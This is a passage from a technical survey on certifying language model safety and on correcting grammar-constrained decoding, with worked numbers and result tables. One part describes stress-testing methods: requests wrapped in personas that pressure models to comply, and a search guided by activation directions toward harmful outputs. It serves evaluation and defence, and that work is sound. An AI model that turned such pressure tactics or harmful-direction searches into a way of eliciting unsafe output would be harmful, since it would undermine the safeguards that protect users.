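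For Llama-3.3-70B on secure code, BEAVER certified 155 of 300 prompts as risky, which gives a 95% interval of 45.9% to 57.4% for the share it can certify as risky. The upper end does not limit the true risky share, because BEAVER left 120 prompts undecided and any of them may be risky. Counting those as risky too gives 275 of 300, with an upper limit of about 95%. The true risky share is therefore between about 46% and 95%.

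On privacy, the certified share was at least 42% for every model. The five intervals overlap, so the test doesn't show that any model leaks less than another. On toxicity, the lower bounds ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

These percentages apply to sets of prompts that the researchers built. They took 32 or 50 requests per task and wrapped each in variations of a persona that pressures the model to comply. The privacy set has 10,000 prompts, all based on a single persona. A developer who wants a certificate for real use would have to draw prompts from real traffic.

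Earlier certificates for prompt distributions rely on sampled responses as well as sampled prompts. LLMCert-B, a framework by Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, gives high-confidence bounds on the probability of an unbiased response when prompts vary in the demographic group they mention. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, by Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, extends statistical guarantees to distributions of multi-turn conversations. A bound on the average probability of a bad response can give a very different impression from a bound on the share of risky prompts. If a model broke a rule 11% of the time on every prompt, the average would be 11%, but every prompt would be risky at a threshold of 0.9 for the probability of following the rule.

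### Building a Markov chain from the model

Engineers have long checked systems that behave randomly, such as network protocols, by describing them as Markov chains. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the system ever reaches a given kind of state. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, apply this method to models that generate sequences token by token. Each prefix becomes a state, and the token probabilities become the transition probabilities.

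The chain would be far too large if it included every prefix, so the program cuts off any token with a probability below 0.5%, any path with a total probability below 0.0001 and any path longer than 20 tokens. It sends the cut-off probability to special end states. The probability of reaching a valid, finished output in the reduced chain is a lower bound on the true value, and adding the cut-off probability gives an upper bound. These are the same bounds as BEAVER's, but with fixed cut-offs instead of a search by probability. An optional refinement step restores the most probable missing branches. The model checker adds a formal language for properties, so a user can check whether one event comes before another without writing a new search program.

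LLMChecker, an earlier tool presented in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a chosen total probability or number of tokens. It sends the rest to a terminal state and reports exact results for this reduced process rather than such an interval. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, only 12% is left after 20 tokens. Even if biased text had zero probability in the reduced process, the other 88% would be unexamined.

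Spieker and colleagues mainly study a small model that plans manufacturing steps for a part. When it always chose the most probable token, the version trained on 15% of the data reproduced the reference plan for every part in the test set. The lower bound on its probability of producing a complete, well-formed plan averaged 0.907, compared with 0.974 for the version trained on 70%. The remaining 9.3% was in branches that the program had cut off. They present this 9.3% as a risk that accuracy hides, but the true probability of a well-formed plan could be anywhere from 0.907 to 1.

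The same uncertainty affects their test of whether shaping steps come before finishing steps. They compute the share of parts for which a correctly ordered plan has a certified probability of at least 0.9, and call it population coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage of valid outputs. This share rose from 25.2% with 10% of the training data to 97.1% with 30%. But with 10% or more of the data, no retained path had the steps in the wrong order, so the rise may come mostly from the shrinking cut-off probability. The true share at 10% could therefore be much higher than 25.2%.

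The second case is a model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as text, with a chemistry program as the checker. For the 90 prompts (of 200) where the search found at least one valid molecule, the lower bounds on probability averaged 0.248 for a complete string and 0.084 for a valid molecule, so about two thirds of the probability on completed strings belonged to chemically invalid ones. But the completed strings held only a quarter of the total probability, so the average valid mass on these prompts could be as high as 0.84. Building the chain took eight minutes per prompt on average, although outputs were limited to 20 tokens.

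### Searching only for violations

BEAVER can miss rare violations because it leaves anything below its tolerance unresolved. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for violations directly and give only a lower bound on their total probability. They first compute the direction in which the model's internal activations differ between 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. The search then favours prefixes that are probable and close to the harmful direction, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful outputs it finds. If the direction is badly chosen, the search finds less and the bound is weaker, but the bound is still correct.

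With a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting, plain sampling found no harmful response to any of four requests, while the guided search usually found some. The search's lower bounds on the probability of a harmful response were at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and sometimes below 10⁻³⁰. For one request to Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1, the lower bound was 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval was 0.052, more than 100,000 times higher. Such bounds prove that the model can produce a harmful response, but they give little information about how often it does.

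Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 200 combinations of model and prompt. The method certified 51 as risky, while BEAVER certified 92, and it can't certify any prompt as safe. But the comparison used the 10% threshold for violations, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for violations many orders of magnitude rarer.

### Where the bounds stay wide

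All of these methods need the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can apply them to open-weight models but not to most commercial ones. Developers can use them on their own models before release.

Length is a harder limit. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.95 at every step. Its most probable 32-token response has a probability of 19%, but at 200 tokens this falls to 0.0035%. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would abandon even that 200-token response after 135 tokens, and the lower bound would stay at 0. Prefix checks can still lower the upper bound if violations appear early.

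A smaller tolerance helps slowly. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the 300 secure-code prompts:

| Tolerance | Average gap between the bounds | Open prompts | Model calls per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 176 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 143 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 99 | 6,126 |

Each tenfold reduction shrinks the gap by a little over a third and takes about five times as many calls. If that pattern continued, an average gap of 0.01 would take tens of millions of calls per prompt.

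One way to handle longer outputs is to sample most of the text and bound only the end. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 sampled chains of reasoning contained draft code that passed the security check, but 80 of them led to answers that were certified risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. The bounds apply only to the answer after a given chain, so generalising to other chains reintroduces sampling error.

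The verdicts also depend on the sampling settings. The main experiments use temperature 1 and the full distribution, but deployed models often use a lower temperature and drop improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable ones until their total reaches p. Wadhwa and colleagues checked the secure-code prompts again on Qwen3-4B, using the probabilities that result from such settings:

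| Setting | Risky | Safe | Open | Model calls per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1, full distribution | 103 | 53 | 144 | 1,134 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98 | 148 | 54 | 531 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 | 189 | 9 | 305 |
| Always the most probable token | 85 | 215 | 0 | 27 |

Anyone who deploys a model with fixed settings should therefore check it with those settings, which also takes less compute. A certificate for temperature 1 is more relevant for models with open weights, because the developer can't control how others sample from them.

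Finally, the bounds depend on how the checker defines a violation, and they don't account for its mistakes. The toxicity rule counts a response as a violation if Detoxify gives any prefix of it a score of at least 0.5. In an earlier set of 318 prompts, moving that cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. The bounds also don't account for slight variation in the model's reported probabilities from run to run. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same verification, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed.

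## Correcting masked decoding with estimates of future validity

Masking guarantees valid outputs but changes how often each one appears. Correcting this exactly requires the future validity of every candidate token, so practical methods estimate it from earlier samples, by looking ahead, or from the parser's state.

### How masking changes the proportions

In the five-bit example with a uniform model, the conditional target gives each of the 17 valid strings (00000 and all that begin with 1) a probability of 1/17. Masking starts with 0 half the time and then allows only zeros, so it produces 00000 with probability 1/2 and each of the other 16 strings with probability 1/32.

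The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Here that set contains only 00000, and the distance is 1/2 − 1/17 = 15/34, or 0.441. Under the skewed model, which emits 0 with probability 0.9, masking gives 00000 a probability of 0.9 and the target gives it 0.855, so the distance is only 0.045 under the same rule.

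The distortion comes from rescaling at every step. When the mask removes half the probability, the probabilities of the remaining tokens double. Under the uniform model, 00000 passes through four such steps and ends up 16 times as probable as it was originally, while strings that begin with 1 keep their original probabilities. The conditional target instead multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same factor, 1/Z, which is 32/17 here.

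A tester can estimate the distance from masked outputs alone. If w(x) is the product of the feasible masses along output x and Z is the valid mass, then

distance = ½ × average of |1 − w(x)/Z| over masked outputs

In the example, w is 1/16 or 1, each half the time. Both values give |1 − w/Z| = 15/17, so the distance is 15/34 again. The estimate of Z usually comes from the same products, so this check can fail in the same way as the masked estimate of the valid mass. In the 21-bit example, the true distance is 0.998, but most runs of 500 masked outputs would give an estimate of 0.

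Park and colleagues showed the effect on a real model in 2024. They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string that ends with 1, and about 90% of its unconstrained answers did. Once a mask enforced the five-bit rule, only 30% did, because about half the outputs started with 0 and the mask forced those to be 00000. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) derives a related distortion that occurs in diffusion language models even when each round of sampling is exact. These models fill in tokens over several rounds instead of from left to right.

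### The exact correction

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let V be the event that the finished output is valid. The probability of token y after prefix s, given V, is

P(y | s, V) = P(y | s) × P(V | sy) / P(V | s)

The last two probabilities are the future validities Φ(sy) and Φ(s), so this is the conditional target's rule from the first section. The sampler multiplies the probability of each token y by Φ(sy) and rescales the results to sum to one.

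Mathematicians call this reweighting a Doob transform, after Joseph Doob. Masking uses the same formula with Φ set to 1 for every allowed token.

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking is exact at a given step if and only if all the allowed tokens have the same future validity, as do Nie and colleagues. That shared value can be low, so a low valid mass doesn't by itself mean that masking distorts the distribution. For example, if the only rule is that the last of five bits must be 1, a uniform model has a valid mass of 1/2. Both choices for each of the first four bits also have a future validity of 1/2, so masking reproduces the conditional target exactly.

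When the future validities differ, Nie and colleagues give a formula for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each step, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

KL(target, masked) = Σ q(y | s) × ln(Φ(sy) / Φ̄), summed over the allowed tokens

Here q is the conditional target and Φ̄ is the average future validity of the allowed tokens, weighted by their masked probabilities. For the first bit under the uniform model, Φ̄ is 17/32 and the divergence is 0.469. The divergence is zero at later steps, because the mask removes no tokens after a first 1 and only one token is allowed at each step after a first 0. For a whole output, the divergence is the sum of the step values, averaged over outputs drawn from the target.

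Alpay and Senturk also bound the total variation distance of one step by √(½ ln Γ), where Γ is the largest future validity among the allowed tokens divided by the smallest. In the example, Γ is 16 and the bound is 1.18, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 1. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound of (√Γ − 1)/(√Γ + 1), which is 0.6 for the example. If the future validities differ by at most 10%, this bound is 0.024.

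An approximate correction leaves some error. If every estimate is within δ of the true future validity, and δ is smaller than Φ̄, Nie and colleagues prove that

distance at this step ≤ δ / (Φ̄ − δ)

The distance is at most 0.11 when Φ̄ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, but when Φ̄ = 0.001, an error of only 0.0005 raises the bound to 1. Relative errors are less of a problem, because if every estimate is within 10% of the true value, the distance is at most 0.11 no matter how small Φ̄ is. In the worst case, the errors from all the steps of an output add up.

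### Measured distortion

Nie and colleagues studied masking in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and accepts or rejects them. The acceptance rule makes the output follow the large model's distribution exactly, so developers call the method lossless. With a mask, however, the output follows the masked distribution, so the distortion from masking remains. In 33 combinations of model settings and rules, samples stayed within 0.007 of the masked distribution.

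For five small JSON languages, the researchers listed every valid string and queried Qwen3-8B at every prefix. They could then calculate both distributions without sampling:

| Fields | Valid strings | Distance | Change from the conditional target to masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | 3 | 0.188 | "error" rises from 8% to 27% |
| Type and value | 4 | 0.421 | Type b rises from 1.7% to 43.8% |
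| Action and target | 18 | 0.174 | Probability shifts between field values |
| Method and path | 24 | 0.681 | The favourite changes from a metrics path to an API path |
| Flag and code | 2,000 | 0.244 | "true" with code 000 rises from 1.0% to 12.1% |

The distortion also depends on the prompt. Across three prompt wordings for each of the first four languages, the distance averaged 0.405 and was never below 0.119.

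On balanced brackets nested at most three deep, the distance was 0.996. Strings in these experiments can have up to sixteen brackets, so there are 988 valid strings, including the empty one. In a second run, the distance was 0.99995. The empty string had more than 99.9999999% of the probability under the conditional target, but masking would return it only about five times in 100,000.

The same paper reports a distance of 0.418 for the same bracket rule in a toy language model, which the researchers used to compare estimators because its exact future validities are easy to compute. The average future validity of the toy model's allowed tokens is 0.467, whereas the valid mass of Qwen3-8B on this task is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Ten other random versions of the toy model had an average distance of 0.319. The 0.418 figure is therefore useful for comparing estimators but doesn't measure distortion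 in a real model.

All these measurements come from languages whose valid strings a program can list or group exactly. The JSON languages had fixed spacing and no free text. For ordinary schemas with free text, the researchers tested whether the software worked but couldn't calculate the conditional target, so the size of the distortion for those schemas is unknown.

A large language can still have a compact description. One test used the 614 million 30-bit strings with at most 15 ones, and a model that emits 1 with probability 0.7 at every position. An automaton with 496 states was enough to calculate the distance between masked decoding and the target, which was 0.909. Under masking, 70% of outputs start with 1, compared with 48.2% under the target, so masking uses up the permitted ones too early. This calculation works because the model's probabilities are the same at every position. With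 a real language model, the probability that an output will end up valid depends on the whole prefix, so an exact table needs a model call for each prefix.

Distortion may also show up as outputs that never end. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that models under constraints sometimes repeat themselves forever, and that smaller models do so more often. Penalizing repeated tokens can help, but it doesn't correct the distribution. If outputs that hit the length limit count as invalid, tokens that lead into these loops have low future validity, and the Doob transform makes them rarer.

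### Learning from earlier samples

Park and colleagues introduced the method ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures) in 2024. It improves its estimates of future validity with each output:

1. Start with an estimate of 1 for every prefix the mask allows, which is the same as masking.
2. Draw an output, using the current estimates as correction factors.
3. Go back along the output from the end. At each prefix, multiply the probability of every next token by the current estimate for the prefix it leads to, and add up the products. Forbidden tokens count as 0. The sum is the prefix's new estimate.
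4. Draw the next output with the new estimates.

The estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge to them as samples accumulate. In the five-bit example, a first output of 00000 lowers the estimate for 0000 to 1/2, for 000 to 1/4, for 00 to 1/8 and for 0 to 1/16. These estimates are exact, so the next output starts with 0 with the correct probability of 1/17. In the 21-bit example, one all-zero output is likewise enough for ASAp to start with 1 at the correct rate, about 99.9% of the time.

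ASAp is slow when the failures are spread over many branches. Suppose a model generates 21 bits uniformly at random. Every string that begins with 1 is valid, but a string that begins with 0 is valid only if it contains an even number of ones. The future validity of a first 0 is 1/2, but the mask removes nothing until the last bit. Each output that begins with 0 corrects the estimate for only one of the 524,288 prefixes before that last bit. After 1,000 such outputs, the estimate for a first 0 has fallen only from 1 to 0.999.

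*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes ASAp as a form of sampling without replacement, because ASAp can avoid an error only after sampling it. When there are many possible errors, ASAp is about as slow as drawing unconstrained outputs and discarding the invalid ones. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues note that in Park and colleagues' own experiments, ASAp could take thousands of samples to start converging.

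### Looking ahead from each candidate

Another approach makes a new estimate of future validity at every position. For each candidate token, one-step lookahead adds up the probabilities of the tokens that the mask would allow next. In the five-bit example, this gives 1/2 for a first 0 and 1 for a first 1, so the sampler produces 00000 with probability 1/3. The distance to the target falls from 0.441 to 0.275. The estimate for a first 0 is too high because it ignores the three forced zeros after the next token.

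A proper lookahead needs a model call for each candidate. Nie and colleagues also tested a cheap version that reuses the probabilities from the current position, as if the candidate wouldn't change them. A third option is to use rollouts, which are unmasked continuations from the candidate, and take the share that end in a valid output. These are the results for brackets with the toy model:

| Method | Distance to the target | Extra model calls per position |
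| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 0.418 | 0 |
| One-step lookahead with reused probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One-step lookahead with new probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Four rollouts per candidate | 0.047 | 43 |
| Eight rollouts per candidate | 0.018 | 86 |
| Exact table, computed beforehand | 0.014 | 0 |

Even the exact table has a distance of 0.014, because the researchers estimated each distance from 10,000 outputs. Eight rollouts are therefore about as good as the exact table here, but 86 extra model calls per position are too many for live use. Rollouts also work poorly when future validities are very small. If one candidate has a future validity of one in a thousand and another one in a million, eight rollouts will almost always give an estimate of 0 for both.

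The lookahead that reuses probabilities to save computation is unreliable. With a toy model on four small JSON languages, it reduced the distance from 0.247 to 0.008 for one language but increased it for the other three, for instance from 0.843 to 0.880. In those three, a single token can completely change what may follow, so the reused probabilities are misleading.

For a language small enough to list, the exact table is the best choice. With Qwen3-8B and a real draft model, it reduced the average distance on the first four JSON languages from 0.350 to 0.017. Generation slowed by 12%, from 91.7 to 81.1 tokens per second.

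### Predicting validity from the parser's state

Masking software already tracks an output's position in the grammar. Özgü and colleagues use this information in SHIM, a small trained model that predicts future validity. SHIM learns only the correction factor, whereas methods based on hidden Markov models imitate the language model's whole distribution.

The prediction uses the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. Suppose the model is writing the expression (bvand s t), where bvand is an operator, and has reached "(bv". The parser still needs a complete operator, and the lexer has narrowed the options to bvand, bvlshr and bvor. The candidate token may then determine which of the three it is.

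For training data, Özgü and colleagues draw 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar and run each through the parser. Each token gives one training row with the two states, the token and a label for whether the finished output was valid. They fit either a logistic regression or a small neural network, which takes at most five minutes. During generation, the sampler multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the prediction and rescales. Every finished output is still valid because the mask still applies.

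The main test used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The table gives the average KL divergence from the conditional target:

| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

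The logistic regression matched or beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also slightly faster, probably because it avoided choices that force long completions. The version that uses only the candidate token beat masking on only half the grammars, so the parser and lexer states account for much of the gain.

ASAp did worse than masking on 11 grammars, although it starts from masking and should improve with more samples. Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples because it required too much computation. A plausible explanation is that ASAp had lowered its estimates only for the prefixes it had visited, which pushed later outputs towards unvisited prefixes whose estimates were still 1. The result therefore shows how ASAp performs after 100 samples, but not how close it can eventually get to the model's distribution over valid outputs.

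The logistic regression reduced the divergence for three of four SQL queries. For the fourth, the only one that joins two tables, the divergence rose from 0.251 to 0.375. SHIM took between four and five seconds per output on these queries, compared with 80 seconds for ASAp. On the full SQL grammar, a single ASAp sample took about 84 minutes.

Özgü and colleagues' measure of divergence could miss a large distortion. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs, keep the valid ones and compare the distributions only on those strings. If a method often produces a valid string outside this set, the score doesn't change. In the 21-bit example, nearly all of the model's valid unconstrained outputs begin with 1, and masking preserves their relative probabilities. Masking would therefore usually get a perfect score of 0, although 99.9% of its outputs are the all-zero string.

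SHIM also needs valid outputs to learn from. If the valid mass is 0.001, the 1,000 training completions contain no valid output 37% of the time, and at 10⁻⁷ they almost never contain one. Each new grammar or language model requires new training data. The experiments cover only one model with 7 billion parameters and don't show whether a correction fitted on one prompt works for very different prompts with the same grammar.

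### Training the model instead

*GrammarRL* trains the language model itself to work better under a mask, without needing correct answers. For each training input, the model generates three random outputs under the mask and one by beam search, which keeps several promising prefixes at each step. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how probable it is given the input and how well the copy could reconstruct the input from it. Training then makes the outputs with above-average scores more probable.

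The method scored 9.8 points higher on average than masked decoding that picks the most probable token, over three tasks and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were translation into sign-language glosses, classification of scientific abstracts and extraction of names. The method needs both scores. On name extraction, the largest model's result fell from 0.752 to 0.597 with the reconstruction score alone, but rose to 0.787 with the combined score.

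After training, generation takes no extra time, but every new grammar requires another training run. *GrammarRL* also doesn't sample from the original model's conditional target. It is trained to produce better answers, which may occur in quite different proportions.

### When a faithful sample is a poor answer

The conditional target is the right one to use when the proportions matter. If a program draws many outputs to estimate the model's probability for each status, masking would produce "error" about three times too often. The conditional target can also give better individual answers, as in the Mixtral example, where most outputs under masking did not reflect the prompt.

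But the target only preserves the model's preferences, which may be of little use when the model rarely produces a valid output. Qwen3-8B on the bracket task is an extreme case, because a perfect correction would almost always return an empty string, which a user who asks for brackets doesn't want. Masking does write brackets, even though its distance from the target is close to 1. A better remedy is to rule out the empty string or to rewrite the prompt so that the model produces valid answers more often.

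A user who wants one good answer may not need a faithful sample. *GrammarRL* compared several ways of decoding with its smallest model. Importance sampling with ten candidates scored 0.302 on gloss translation, below the 0.339 from taking the most probable allowed token. It did better on the other two tasks, scoring 0.442 against 0.386 and 0.511 against 0.434. The method also scored each candidate on how well it preserved the input, and it returned the best candidate instead of a random draw, so this isn't a clean test of the conditional target. Still, the mixed results suggest checking answer quality separately from distance to the target.

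Before implementing a correction, a developer can draw a few hundred unconstrained outputs and read the valid ones. If these are good answers, the conditional target is worth approximating. If they are poor, or if no outputs are valid, changing the prompt, the rule or the model is likely to help more than the correction.

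## Computing future validity in a simpler model

An exact table of a language model's future validity needs an entry for every prefix. A model with limited memory needs a much smaller table, because many prefixes share the same future. Several methods therefore train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, compute future validity in the simpler model, and use the result to correct the language model's probabilities. Unlike rollouts, this takes no extra language model calls during generation.

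### A model with a few hidden states

A hidden Markov model has a hidden state, which takes one of h values. At each position, the model moves at random from the current hidden state to the next one, then draws a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The probability of tokens x₁ to xₙ together with hidden states z₁ to zₙ is

p(x, z) = p(z₁) × p(x₁ | z₁) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(x₂ | z₂) × … × p(zₙ | zₙ₋₁) × p(xₙ | zₙ)

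Summing over all sequences of hidden states gives the probability of the text. Given the current hidden state, earlier tokens do not affect what follows.

To train the imitation, a developer draws unconstrained outputs from the language model and adjusts the hidden Markov model to make them as probable as possible. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* that this minimises the KL divergence between the two models. Training doesn't involve the constraint, so the same imitation works for every constraint. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* reports that, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, drawing two million outputs took about two GPU-hours and training the hidden Markov model took between 0.2 and 3 GPU-hours.

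During generation, the sampler chooses token y after prefix s with probability proportional to

p(y | s) × Φ̃(sy)

where p is the language model and Φ̃ is the future validity in the hidden Markov model. With the true future validity Φ in place of Φ̃, this would be the exact correction. A token that rules out every valid completion has Φ̃ = 0, so finished outputs are valid even if the imitation is poor.

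### Pairing automaton states with hidden states

For a constraint in the form of a deterministic automaton, the backward count from earlier needs only one change. The program keeps a value for each pair of automaton state and hidden state, and it adds up probabilities instead of counting strings. Let V(q, z, r) be the probability of ending with a valid output after exactly r more tokens, if the automaton is in state q and the hidden state is z. Then:

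V(q, z, 0) = 1 if q is final, and 0 otherwise

V(q, z, r) = Σ p(z′ | z) × p(x | z′) × V(q′, z′, r − 1), summed over all hidden states z′ and tokens x, where q′ is the state x leads to

This example uses the five-bit rule, under which a string is valid if it is 00000 or begins with 1, and a model with two hidden states. State A emits 0 with probability 0.9, and state B with probability 0.5. The model starts in A or B with equal probability. Before each bit after the first, it switches states with probability 0.2.

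After a first 1, the automaton is in the state Free, where every completion is valid and all values are 1. After a first 0, it is in Zeros, where only another 0 is allowed. With one symbol left, the values are

V(Zeros, A, 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

V(Zeros, B, 1) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

and with two symbols left, the value for A is

V(Zeros, A, 2) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.648

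The remaining values follow in the same way:

| Symbols left | Zeros, A | Zeros, B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.390 | 0.198 |

The sampler can't observe the hidden state, so it averages over its possible values. After a first 0, the hidden state is A with probability 0.45/0.70 = 0.643, because A emits zeros more often. The future validity is therefore 0.643 × 0.390 + 0.357 × 0.198 = 0.322. If the language model gives a first 0 a probability of 0.7, masking leaves it at 0.7, while the correction lowers it to 0.7 × 0.322 / (0.7 × 0.322 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.429.

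### From keywords to automata and stacks

Zhang, Dang and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 with GeLaTo, which could only require that certain keywords appear in the text, in any inflection. They guided GPT2-large with a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states, and every output contained its keywords. The running time doubled with each additional keyword.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presents Ctrl-G, which accepts any deterministic automaton and uses the recursion above. Generating n tokens takes time of order nmh², where m is the number of transitions in the automaton. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck followed in 2025 with TRACE, which Sun and Meel cite in connection with removing toxic language from text.

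The automaton and the hidden Markov model can also be combined into a single model. The 2026 paper on tractable proposals treats the automaton's transitions as hidden states and multiplies the two models. The product is another hidden Markov model, with one hidden state for each pair of an original hidden state and an automaton transition. Using the full transition matrix would be slow, so the program applies the two parts in turn. With 1,024 hidden states and 1,000 automaton transitions, this takes about two billion operations per step instead of a trillion.

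If the automaton is deterministic, the product is exactly the hidden Markov model's distribution over valid strings. If the automaton is nondeterministic, the product weights each string by its number of accepting runs, the same double counting that makes a plain count wrong. The method, called P-GCD, still works because it uses the product only to propose tokens and then corrects a group of parallel outputs with importance weights.

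Without that correction, the proposals were not clearly better than masking. In a test on 500 database questions, using a nondeterministic automaton for SQL, P-GCD was right on 56.2% of questions with a single output per question, and masking on 59.8%. With four parallel outputs, P-GCD reached 67.9% and masking 65.4%. The standard error of each figure is about two percentage points, so neither difference is conclusive. In a separate timing test on function calls, P-GCD took 5.3 milliseconds per token with 1,024 hidden states and 17.3 with 16,384, while masking took 1.8.

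Nested formats such as JSON need an automaton with a stack, which holds, for example, the brackets still to be closed. The automaton can read and replace only the top symbol. A finite automaton would need a separate state for every possible stack. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) describes PASTA-G, which avoids this by computing, for each stack symbol, the probability of removing it in exactly u tokens. Combining the values for the symbols on a stack gives the values for the whole stack.

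Suppose two brackets are open, four tokens are left, and the output must end exactly when both are closed. If opening and closing brackets are equally probable, the inner bracket closes in one token with probability 1/2, which leaves three tokens for the outer one, and in three tokens with probability 1/8, which leaves one. The total probability is therefore 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/8. With a hidden Markov model, the table also records the hidden state before and after each removal from the stack. The calculation takes polynomial time for every deterministic automaton with a stack, a class that covers the grammars of most programming languages.

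### Weighted samples for nondeterministic automata

Ctrl-G's recursion needs a deterministic automaton, which may be too large to build. NFA-LM, by Sun and Meel, works directly on the nondeterministic automaton. It adapts Meel and de Colnet's layered samples, but builds them backward from the end of the output and keeps separate samples for each pair (q, z) of an automaton state q and a hidden state z.

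The program starts with the empty suffix, which has a weight of 1. To build the samples for a pair (q, z), it takes the stored suffixes of every pair (q′, z′) that can follow and puts the connecting token x in front of each, which multiplies the suffix's weight by p(z′ | z) × p(x | z′). The program then thins the samples until every suffix is present with probability ρ times its weight, whereas the unweighted scheme gives all strings the same probability. The remaining steps are the same, except that they estimate V(q, z, r) instead of a number of strings.

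A suffix with twice the weight is present twice as often, so counting suffixes gives a total probability. Each suffix includes its sequence of hidden states, so the same tokens with two different hidden sequences are two separate suffixes, and the sum includes both.

The program removes duplicates with the same fixed-order rule as the unweighted scheme, leaving one run for each suffix. Sun and Meel call this the canonical run. For Alice Bob Bob Alice, the canonical run in their ordering is the one whose pair begins at the second word.

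During generation, the program combines the samples of all automaton states that the prefix could have reached and averages over the hidden states, as in the five-bit example. It repeats the whole calculation several times, and the sampler uses the median result.

### What the guarantee covers

Sun and Meel prove two bounds for a chosen relative error ε and failure probability δ. For any fixed output that the hidden Markov model can produce, the estimates at all its prefixes are within a factor of 1 ± ε of the exact values, with probability at least 1 − δ. Also with probability at least 1 − δ, the total variation distance between the output distributions of NFA-LM and a sampler that uses exact values is at most nε, where n is the output length.

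The running time is of order |V|n²m³h²/ε², times logarithmic factors, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and m is now the number of automaton states. Compared with the unweighted scheme, the hidden states and the vocabulary add a factor of |V|h².

The second bound is uninformative at the settings Sun and Meel tested. With ε = 0.1 and 64 tokens, it allows a distance of up to 6.4, but the distance can never exceed 1. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.05 would require ε = 0.00078 and about 16,000 times as much computation.

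At the tested settings, their formulas for the number of samples require roughly 400 million sample sets for every pair of automaton state and hidden state at every position, and the whole calculation must be repeated 19 times. The tested program finishes in half a minute, so it can't be drawing that many. It presumably takes shortcuts that the proofs may not cover.

### The test on 500 constraints

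Sun and Meel tested NFA-LM on 500 constraints from ten families whose constraints have small nondeterministic automata but very large deterministic ones. One family requires that at least one of several keywords occur exactly once. With 20 keywords, the nondeterministic automaton needs a few dozen states, while the deterministic one needs on the order of 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion. Outputs could have up to 64 tokens, and each method had 256 seconds per constraint. The hidden Markov models had 128 states.

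The table compares NFA-LM with Ctrl-G, the masking program XGrammar, and models given the constraint only in their prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna graded the fluency and coherence of the valid outputs from 1 to 4. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen3.5-2B and the second for Gemma-4-E2B.

| Method | Constraints satisfied | Average seconds | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 38.0% / 45.4% | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.89 / 2.70 |
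| XGrammar | 100% / 100% | 2.8 / 2.5 | 1.75 / 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 45.2% / 43.4% | 152.6 / 155.6 | 2.58 / 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% / 100% | 27.7 / 28.5 | 2.44 / 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed mostly on the larger constraints, where it ran out of time or memory. Sun and Meel chose constraint families that are difficult for deterministic automata, so Ctrl-G's success rate on them is weak evidence of how it performs on ordinary constraints with small automata.

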